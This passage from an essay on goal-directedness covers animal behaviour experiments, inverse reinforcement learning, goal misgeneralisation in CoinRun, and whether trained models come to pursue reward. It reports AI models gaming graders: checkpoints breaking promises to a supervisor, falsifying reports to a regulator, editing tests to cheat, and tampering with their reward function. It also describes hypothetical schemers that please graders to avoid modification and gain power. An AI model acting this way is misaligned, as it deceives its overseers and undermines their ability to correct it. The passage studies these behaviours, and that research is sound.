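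The black hole is a weak example for the sceptic, because an experimenter could put the mouse far enough away to escape and see whether it left. Like the mazes in which every door is red, the example shows that some situations give no evidence about goals.

Their problem of granularity is harder. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. We can describe a goal by a list of conditions, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and we can always describe a more specific goal by adding another condition, $p_{n+1}$. If the extra condition has held every time the mouse got the cheese, we can't tell from its past behavior which of the two goals it has. An experimenter can test the conditions one at a time, for example by offering buffalo cheese, but there are always more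 conditions to test.

A system's behavior fits many descriptions of its goal partly because any finite set of observations fits many theories. People don't conclude from this that physics depends on the observer. But some questions about goals may also have no answer. There is probably no fact about whether a mouse would be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese. The mouse's goal may be vague in the way "tall" is vague, so that several precise descriptions fit it equally well. Even so, vague terms have clear cases. A man of 175 cm may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but a man of 210 cm is tall. Similarly, a mouse that crosses an electrified floor for cheese and ignores pebbles has a goal that involves the cheese.

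Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard models treat one agent at a time. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that this difficulty might show only that the models are inadequate, not that the mice have no goals.

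They argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that another program couldn't tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, because on most accounts a network that only sorts points has no goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, but object to treating a score as a property of the system, because it describes how well a particular model fits the system.

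### Goals that observers project

Okasha raises a different doubt, about why people call so many things goal-directed. Philosophers have applied the term to the growth of an embryo, the healing of a wound, a bird's migration, the writing of an article and the working of an engine, which have quite different mechanisms. Biologists use "function" all the time, but "goal-directed" isn't a technical term in their field. Neuroscientists and psychologists do use it often.

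He suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except their effect on us. Psychologists have found that people, even young children, tend to see purpose where there is none. A tadpole's development may look to us as if someone were carrying out a plan, and we then project that plan's goal onto the tadpole.

Such a bias would explain why we see goals that aren't there, but it doesn't show that all goals are illusory. People also see faces in clouds, which is no reason to doubt that people have faces. Okasha reasonably concludes only that goal-directed processes form a real class if they share an inner representation of their end point, and that otherwise we should accept that the class is projected.

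Okasha is also much less sceptical about animal behaviour than about tadpoles. If inner representations cause much of what humans do, evolution and the similarity of nervous systems make it likely that they also cause some of what other animals do. For instance, a piping plover may pretend to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from its young, and it adjusts the display to where the predator is and how it moves. One researcher argued that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the predator away. Okasha thinks some such attributions are projections, as with the Portia spider, but sees no reason to think all of them are.

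### An experimenter who can build any maze

Amin and Singh give the most direct mathematical reply to the sceptic. They separate differences between rewards that never affect behaviour, such as whether we count in dollars or cents, from differences that don't affect it in one environment but may affect it in another. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, and this path sometimes passes through another square, $y$. The agent may care only about $x$, or it may also like $y$ a little. If the experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ only four, and the agent goes to $y$, then it values $y$ too.

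If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, there is a systematic way to find the whole reward function:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states. Each experiment can test many pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state $s$, offer a choice between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best state otherwise.
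3. Raise $\alpha$ if the agent takes the gamble and lower it if the agent stays, halving the range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

If the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1, the value of $s$ is $1 - \alpha$. A mouse indifferent between water and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of an empty bowl and a 70 per cent chance of cheese values water at 0.7. The number of experiments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, fewer than thirty experiments are enough.

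Amin and Singh think such complete control of an environment is unrealistic, so they also studied a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten grid where the experimenter could only put up walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When they used only one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses many tasks to reduce the ambiguity, in order to predict what is best in new ones.

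This refutes the claim that behaviour can never reveal a goal, but only under strong assumptions. The reward has to depend only on the state, which excludes the new rewards in the two-room table. An agent with no preferences could also give any answers, so the method never proves that an agent cares about something. Above all, the agent has to act optimally in every environment. If it reliably chose what it liked least, the method would rank the worst state as the best and invert every value, with no sign of the error. The result therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any planner.

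### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An agent can also choose well given its own beliefs and still surprise us, because its expectations about a new situation differ from ours. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far past behaviour lets us predict what such an agent will do. They assume that the agent maximises an outcome we can observe and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained. We don't know its *world model*, which is its beliefs about what causes those effects.

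Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. About 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Overall, 40 per cent of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60 per cent on treatment 1. Doctors want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that puts their blood pressure at that level. One world model that fits all the data implies that 20 per cent of these people would do well on treatment 0 and 80 per cent on treatment 1. Another fits equally well but implies 80 per cent on treatment 0 and 40 per cent on treatment 1. We can't tell from the AI's behaviour which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose for them.

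The data do rule some things out. The AI's expected gain from choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 has to lie between −0.4 and 0.8, while without data it could be anywhere between −1 and 1. In other cases the limits are narrow enough to exclude a decision. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, it will not choose $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y{=}1, Z{=}z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, Z{=}z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z{=}z).$$

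Here $Y = 1$ means that the patient does well, and $z$ is the level at which the new drug fixes the blood pressure $Z$. The left-hand side is the worst case for $d$, in which everyone who wasn't already at this level would do badly. The right-hand side is the best case for $d^*$, in which all such people would do well. If $d$ still comes out ahead, $d^*$ can't be the better choice under any world model that fits the data. This condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in training.

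Observing the AI in more environments gives us tighter limits on what it might decide. If the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, but not what, we can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues an inner goal and we know nothing about how that goal relates to the outcome we observe. If we know that the two nearly always agree, we can again set some weak limits.

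Bellot and colleagues prove that some questions about an agent can't be answered from its behaviour, including whether it thinks its decisions are fair. But they also prove that some predictions are wrong on every description that fits the behaviour, so an observer can't describe the agent in just any way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to reduce the remaining uncertainty by judging an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the facts.

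### What would count for or against the sceptic

A sceptic needs two descriptions that give a system incompatible goals and fit the results of every possible test equally well. Two rewards that differ only by a potential aren't enough, because the difference doesn't affect any choice. Two world models aren't enough either if they predict different actions in a new environment, because someone could test the agent there. No test of behaviour can separate Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, but knowing how the system chooses its actions might. If researchers understood completely how a chess player chose her moves, and still found nothing that favoured "wants to win" over "wants to lose but always picks moves that work against that goal", the sceptic would be right about her.

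People who start from different frames might still agree on an agent's goal. Suppose one group changes the colours in the maze, another changes which actions lead where, and a third studies the network without watching the agent move. If all three conclude that the agent pursues red things, and it then heads for a red lamp in a building that none of them used, it would be hard to argue that the goal came from their choice of description. If each group instead found the goal that its own list of variables suggested, and none predicted the new case better than the others, that would support Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of description is arbitrary.

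An experimenter could test whether people project goals onto what they see by showing them moving shapes. Some shapes would correct their course towards a target, while others would replay a recorded path that looks the same. People would presumably see a goal in both. If the experimenter then moved the target, people's predictions would succeed for the shapes that correct their course and fail for the replays, and only the goals seen in the replays would be purely projected.

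## Whether selection for a result produces pursuit of it

Evolution keeps organisms that leave many offspring, and reinforcement learning keeps changes to a network that bring more reward. The survivors are good at what the process selects for, at least in the circumstances in which it selected them. On the second account, a thing's function is by definition whatever result selection favoured. Whether the survivors also aim at that result is an open question.

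### Goals that get the same score

The main reason for doubt is that selection acts on what candidates do, whatever their reasons for doing it. Suppose some candidates have the goal $g_1$ and others have $g_2$. Let $P(g)$ be the share of candidates with goal $g$ before selection, and let $S(g)$ be the chance that a candidate with this goal survives. Then among the survivors

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid \text{survives})}{P(g_2 \mid \text{survives})} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{S(g_1)}{S(g_2)}.$$

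If the two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the process includes, the last factor is 1, and selection does not change the ratio. Suppose a training method tends to produce nine agents that seek red things for every one that seeks doors. If every door in training is red, red-seekers will still outnumber door-seekers nine to one among the successful agents, however harsh the selection is.

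This doesn't show that the survivors have some goal other than X. Aiming at X does as well under selection as the alternatives, and it may be the most common goal among the survivors because it was common to begin with. The argument only removes one reason for thinking that the survivors aim at X.

Exact ties are also rarer than this simple version suggests. Varied situations break them, and so do differences in how much calculation the goals need, which can favor a goal that gives a quick answer. Training adjusts a network instead of just keeping or discarding it, so two networks that act alike may then change in different ways. The goal that training favors can therefore depend on what the network was computing when it did well.

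### Taste buds and children

Biologists measure evolutionary success by *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms don't try to maximise it. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their argument that natural selection has no access to an individual in a particular situation and can't tailor the individual's behaviour to that situation. Selection can only leave behind traits that worked well enough in the past, which the organism then carries out.

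*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them ate better. Today a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people could find then, and in rich countries extra calories do harm, but the taste for sugar and fat hasn't changed. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious.

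People also make deliberate choices that lower their fitness. They use contraception, join celibate religious orders and spend money on hobbies when it could have fed another child. Before reliable contraception, someone who wanted sex and loved the babies that resulted would have left about as many descendants as someone who wanted descendants. With contraception, the two goals lead to different behavior, and many people turn out to have the first. A small family sometimes leaves more grandchildren, because each child gets more food and care. That may explain why some people stop at two, but it doesn't explain why people who have no relatives they could help instead decide to have none.

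Selection can even favour organisms that don't aim at fitness. Langosco and colleagues mention earlier work which found that a learner with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it is trained on a proxy. Food and love are easier to pursue than a number of descendants, and they give feedback sooner. An animal that chose its food by estimating the effect on its number of grandchildren would presumably eat worse than one that liked ripe fruit.

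A system can pursue a goal by executing instructions. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, but people still say that it was trying to win. One could therefore object that "executing adaptations" and "maximising fitness" describe the same behaviour at different levels. But Deep Blue's instructions compared possible positions by how good they were for winning, so it could find a strong move in a position that nobody had foreseen. Nothing comparable adjusts the taste for sugar when sugar becomes harmful.

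### When biologists treat an animal as pursuing fitness

Biologists nevertheless often write as if animals were pursuing fitness. They may say, for example, that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha defends this way of talking, as long as nobody takes it as a description of what goes on in the animal's head. When a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs, its "goal" of having the queen's offspring take their place is the evolutionary function of the behaviour. The bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this.

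He thinks that the talk of goals still adds something to talk of functions. A function belongs to a single trait, while a goal belongs to the whole organism. Treating an organism as an agent that pursues fitness therefore assumes that it has what he calls *unity of purpose*: its traits evolved because they all contribute to the same overall end. The assumption sometimes fails:

- In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that stop them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. They produce far fewer viable sperm as a result. This helps the X chromosome to spread but harms the fly, whose mating behaviour still serves its own reproduction.
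- A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs to get into the sheep. The rest of the ant's behaviour still helps the ant survive.
- Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that don't carry a copy of it. The gene could spread, but we couldn't explain the killing by saying that the mouse is trying to leave surviving offspring.

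Such conflicts are usually small, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. For instance, the process that makes sperm and eggs normally gives each copy of a gene an equal chance of getting into the next generation. So organisms behave as if they pursued fitness most of the time.

This pattern concerns why the traits evolved, though, and we can't use it to predict what the organism will do in new circumstances. A woman who uses contraception may have no selfish chromosomes or parasites. Her traits have as much unity of purpose as anyone's, but she still isn't trying to have as many descendants as possible.

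### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with trained networks can show the same gap more cleanly, because the experimenter controls the selection. In one of the earliest demonstrations, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

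To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. One training process with one reward had therefore produced two parts that tracked different things, neither of which was the coin.

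Moving right scored as well as seeking the coin only because the coin was in the same place in every training level. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. This fits the tie argument well, since a few levels in which the two goals require different actions are enough to give seeking the coin a better score.

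An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if the proxy doesn't match the reward exactly in training. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so most of the task was finding keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The agent behaved as if it had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means to the reward.

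### Whether reward itself is the target

In CoinRun, the question was whether the agent would pursue the thing that earned the reward. A different question is whether a trained system will pursue the reward itself, doing whatever increases it. The small networks trained on CoinRun knew nothing beyond the game, so they could hardly have had the idea of a reward.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not generally optimise reward. The argument concerned common training methods that make an action more likely when high reward follows it. For example, someone might train a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot is dealing with rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever inside it recognises rubbish and reaches for it. It doesn't strengthen an interest in the button, which the robot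 has never thought about. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to want it pressed. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

Turner considered the reply that theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward. These theorems hold for methods like Q-learning if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so real learners leave many actions untried, and training can't reinforce an action that never happens.

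Another reply is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that, by the same reasoning, evolution should produce animals that want fitness, and it generally hasn't.

The argument is harder to defend for language models. The robot started with no information about rewards, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests when its reinforcement learning begins. Its reasoning can therefore include what a grader will reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen such reasoning when it helps. By 2025 Turner accepted that the original argument had overlooked this. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

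Part of the disagreement comes from the term *reward hacking*, which people use for two things. A model may find an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Or it may try to raise the reward number itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Language models often do the first, but the second seems to be rare. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards tampering, and Claude modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Writing in the expected answers is weak evidence that a model is pursuing reward, because a model trying to look competent or finish quickly might do the same.

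Critics have also objected that "the agent's optimisation target" could mean either what the learning algorithm maximises or what the finished policy maximises. Whether the finished policy aims at reward depends on the system. If a program plans by predicting how much reward each action will bring and picking the action with the most, reward is its target in any ordinary sense. Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every system trained with rewards aims at them, but we can't use it to determine what a particular language model has learned.

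### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested this directly in July 2026. In most training tasks, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts the same way as one that pursues what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be whatever scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model that earns high reward without thinking about the grader isn't reward-seeking by this definition.

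The researchers continued training the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They did this rather than state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognise it as a test. The documents described only what various parties reward or prefer, never how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

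At first they changed beliefs about one party at a time, which gave misleading results. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. To avoid this, they set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature while a rival party prefers its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Let $a$ be how often the first copy's work shows the feature, and $b$ how often the second copy's work does. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

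$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm keeps the effect visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare.

They applied this to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, came from a run that trained its abilities and included no safety training. The first features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The tests used 14 sets of coding tasks, and the rival parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to anyone it read about.

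In the more worrying test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed for a coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
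|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, which means that the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time, so learning that the grader rewards honesty accounted for nearly all of its gap. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again the beliefs had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

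These results count against a simple reading of Turner's argument, in which training strengthens only an interest in the task. Whether the late checkpoint was honest depended mostly on what it believed would score well, even when it had also learned that its developers wanted the opposite. Its written reasoning sometimes made this explicit. In one selected example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

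### How far the study goes

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one copy to satisfy the grader, one to satisfy the user and one to satisfy OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party the method should identify. In short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. In the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to satisfy the user leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to how they trained that copy, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

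They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests that scored their code. In short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheats, which suggests that the training taught something broader than particular tricks.

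The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run of one old model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. In two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small and the evidence mixed. The documents used to implant beliefs may have changed the models in unintended ways. Finding a recipe that worked took many attempts, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. Future models might also notice implanted beliefs. The comparison covers only the parties that the experimenters thought of, and something else could influence the model more strongly than the grader does.

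The definition requires the model to represent its grader, but the score only measures how much the model's behaviour depends on an implanted belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, mentions more direct evidence. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. The account treats this as evidence of awareness only, because a model can think about its grader without trying to satisfy it.

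The study doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. A model might please its grader to keep its developers from modifying it, or to gain influence later. Both kinds of model would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed, so both would get a high score. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The late checkpoint tracked what its graders reward, at least in these tests, but we don't know whether reward was its final goal.

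### Three kinds of survivor

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) organises possible motivations by what they cause. It treats a trained AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern spreads if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. In a simple case, a coding agent gets reward for passing tests and for high ratings from a second model. The patterns that led to high reward gain more influence over the AI that people eventually use, and that influence has further effects on the world.

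A motivation can survive by aiming at any of several points along this chain:

| Survivor | What it wants | What it is likely to do once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence over the AI's behaviour | Whatever now brings reward or influence |
| Schemer | Some later result, for which influence is a means | Try to gain long-term power |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the rating model | Depends on the mixture |

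All three can behave identically in training, so this is a version of the tie argument with specific candidates. There is some evidence that models reach the same behaviour by different routes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that two kinds of model, after being rewarded for answering harmful requests, gave harmful answers at similar rates but with very different reasoning.

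Doing what the developers intended often gets a lower score in training than other goals, such as getting reward. If some of the tests for a coding task contain errors, an agent that writes correct code will fail them, while one that wants reward will write whatever passes. The intended goal scores as well as the others only if the reward is right in every case that training covers.

But training doesn't continue until only the best-scoring patterns are left, so a motivation that scores slightly worse can survive if it was common or easy to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris describe considerations that favour different motivations. There are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that pleasing the grader serves its plans, and a fitness-seeker can skip this step. Narrow habits are faster still, but they give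 no guidance on new kinds of task. Nobody has measured how much any of these considerations matters, so the model lists candidates, with reasons for and against each, rather than giving a forecast.

The argument that selecting a model for reward makes it pursue reward also leaves out what happens after the initial training. Developers test a model before they release it, and they may retrain it if they notice that it pursues only reward. An AI might also reflect on its goals and change them, or pick up goals from other AIs, much as people get many of their aims from their culture rather than directly from evolution.

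### When reward-seeking spreads

A toy model shows how the number of different training tasks could decide between reward-seeking and narrower skills. Suppose that in a given task, a language model reasons about how to get reward with probability $p$. When it does, it earns $r$ on average. When it doesn't, it relies on skills specific to the task and earns $l$. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,l.$$

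Training raises $J$ by small steps. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so it is convenient to write $p$ and $l$ as S-shaped functions of two underlying numbers, $z$ and $y$, that training can move freely: $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $l = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The strength of the push on each number is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(r-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

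Suppose the model reasons about reward only 1 per cent of the time, and that doing so helps, with $r = 0.6$ and $l = 0.4$. The push towards more reward-seeking is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2$, or about 0.002. The push towards a better local skill is $0.99 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. If both are equally easy to learn, the local skill soon overtakes reward-seeking. Then $r - l$ becomes negative, and training makes reward-seeking even rarer.

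Now suppose there are 1,000 such tasks, reasoning about reward carries over perfectly from one to another, and local skills don't carry over at all. All the tasks then push on the same $z$, with a total push that starts at about 2, while each local skill gets a push of only 0.24. Reward-seeking becomes common before the local skills do, and the local skills then get little training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for this to happen.

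On these assumptions, a wider range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. This is compatible with the CoinRun result, in which more variety brought the agent closer to the intended goal. Moving the coin separated the goal of getting the coin from that of reaching the right-hand end of the level, but no position of the coin can separate wanting the coin from wanting the reward for it. More variety removes narrow proxies but leaves the goals that fit every task, including wanting reward.

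The toy model assumes that reward-seeking helps at the start and that it transfers better than other skills, and either assumption could be false. Thinking about the grader may not help a model that can't already do the task. Many ordinary abilities, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks and would compete with reward-seeking. Experimenters could measure these quantities in small language models and test whether reward-seeking spreads when the equations imply that it should. The increase in the o3 checkpoints fits the toy model but also fits many other explanations, because nobody measured $r$, $l$ or how well either carried over.

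### Evidence that would settle it

More evidence that a system succeeds at X won't show whether it pursues X if rival goals predict the same success. An experimenter needs cases in which the goals predict different actions, as when psychologists make a food unpleasant and see whether a rat still works for it. With simple game-playing agents, it is enough to move the coin they were trained to reach. A language model may recognise an unusual situation as a test, so changing its beliefs may be more informative than changing its surroundings.

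The same method could separate a final interest in reward from an instrumental one. Suppose copies of a model learn that the grader rewards action A while the developers want action B, and they also learn different things about what the grade will lead to:

| What the model believes about the grade | Wants reward for its own sake | Wants reward to keep its influence | Wants what the developers intend |
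|---|---|---|---|
| It will shape future training | A | A | B |
| Nobody will ever use it | A | No reason to choose A | B |
| It is high for A, but developers will then train the model not to do A | A | Avoids A | B |

The last row adapts a test that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, in which developers credibly offer high reward for something harmful or useless. The test works only if the model believes the offer and cares about more than the next few minutes. A model with mixed motives might fit none of the columns.

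Turner has set a stricter standard for saying that reward is the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that favour maximising reward, would have to produce a system that chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in many different contexts. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal. The o3 checkpoints haven't met this standard. Breaking a promise to finish a task is compatible with wanting the task done. The effect of beliefs about the grader suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but the study included no test in which the model could get reward by leaving the task undone.

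The test's results apply only to the kinds of situation it covered. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that pursued cheating on coding tasks but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. To show that selection produced the goal, experimenters would also have to vary the selection. They could take identical copies of a model, train one set with a reward for X and another with a reward for Y, and give both sets the same tests. If the first set then pursued X and the second pursued Y, even where pursuing narrower proxies or the grader's approval would have led to different behavior, selection for a result would have produced pursuit of it in those models.

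## Whether pursuing a goal requires representing it

One rat may press a lever because it expects food, and another because it has pressed levers so often that seeing one triggers the action. As long as pressing brings food, the two behave the same way. On the inner-state account, only the first rat has the goal of getting food. This account and its rivals disagree partly about how to use the word "goal", which no experiment will settle. But it is an empirical question whether animals and machines that seem to pursue results do so using inner states that represent those results.

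### Rats and spoiled food

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed rather than habitual, which Okasha sets out:

- The goal criterion: the action is sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal.
- The instrumental criterion: the action is sensitive to the causal link between the action and the outcome.

The standard test of the goal criterion is *outcome devaluation*, which means making the outcome worthless to the animal and seeing whether it still acts. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this in three steps:

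1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also got a second kind for free, whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rats eat one kind of pellet and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. For some rats it was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. The rats learned to refuse the pellets that had come before the illness.
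3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The experimenters counted the presses.

Rats that had gone off the pellets they used to work for pressed less than rats that had gone off the free ones.

Withholding the pellets at the end matters because a rat that still received them could press, taste something nasty and learn from that to stop. The free pellets matter because both groups had been ill and both had gone off a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad, and then combined the two. A habit merely strengthened by past rewards contains no information about which pellets it produced, so a rat acting on habit alone would keep pressing, much as the Q-learning maze agent still walks up to a door after we have made the last step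 worthless.

Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, varied how long rats trained to press a lever for food pellets. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after they were put off the pellets. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses would no longer eat the pellets, but they still pressed about as much as rats that had not been put off them.

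The same movement, learned for the same reward, can depend on the value of its outcome after a little training but not after a lot. This complicates inferring goals from how reliably a system gets a result. The rats with the most practice were presumably the most reliable at getting food, but their pressing depended least on whether they wanted it.

### How strict the criteria should be

An experimenter can test the instrumental criterion by switching which action brings food, for example from pressing a lever to pulling a chain. To meet the criterion, the animal must be able to learn the change. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

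Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict, as do several earlier critics. An animal that reasons "if I did this, I would get that" needs to learn about causes. But an animal might act on something like a desire and a belief without reasoning this way. For example, a thirsty animal might remember where the river is and go there, even if it could never learn that a lever controls a tap.

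A defender of the criterion could reply that if an animal keeps doing something no matter how often it fails to bring food, we have little reason to say the animal does it for the food. The thermostat that leaves its heater on while the heater cools the room has the same shortcoming. It seems best to treat the criterion as evidence rather than a requirement. An animal that passes probably acts for the sake of the outcome, while one that fails may have no goal or may be bad at learning about causes.

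Okasha prefers a vaguer standard, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if it is too flexible and complex to explain without appealing to beliefs and desires. Scrub jays may meet this standard. They store food for later, and if other birds are watching, they delay storing it or choose places the other birds can't see. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson argue that the jays' behaviour can't be explained without beliefs, desires and memories.

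The weakness of this standard is that someone may later find a simpler explanation. The Portia spider's detours look planned, but Okasha, following Louise Barrett's 2011 book on animal minds, says the spider needs only a simple rule about horizontal lines. Its surroundings are laid out so that this rule takes it along the most direct route. On this explanation, the spider doesn't have to represent the route internally, because it can follow the lines in front of it.

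The rule may not fully explain the spiders' behavior. In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) let Portia and related spiders see prey from a tower. The spiders then had to climb down, out of sight of the prey, and choose between two walkways. They chose the correct one more often than not, even when they had to walk past the start of the wrong one first. They must have kept some information about where to go, though this could be much less than a plan of the whole route.

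### Plans inside a box-pushing network

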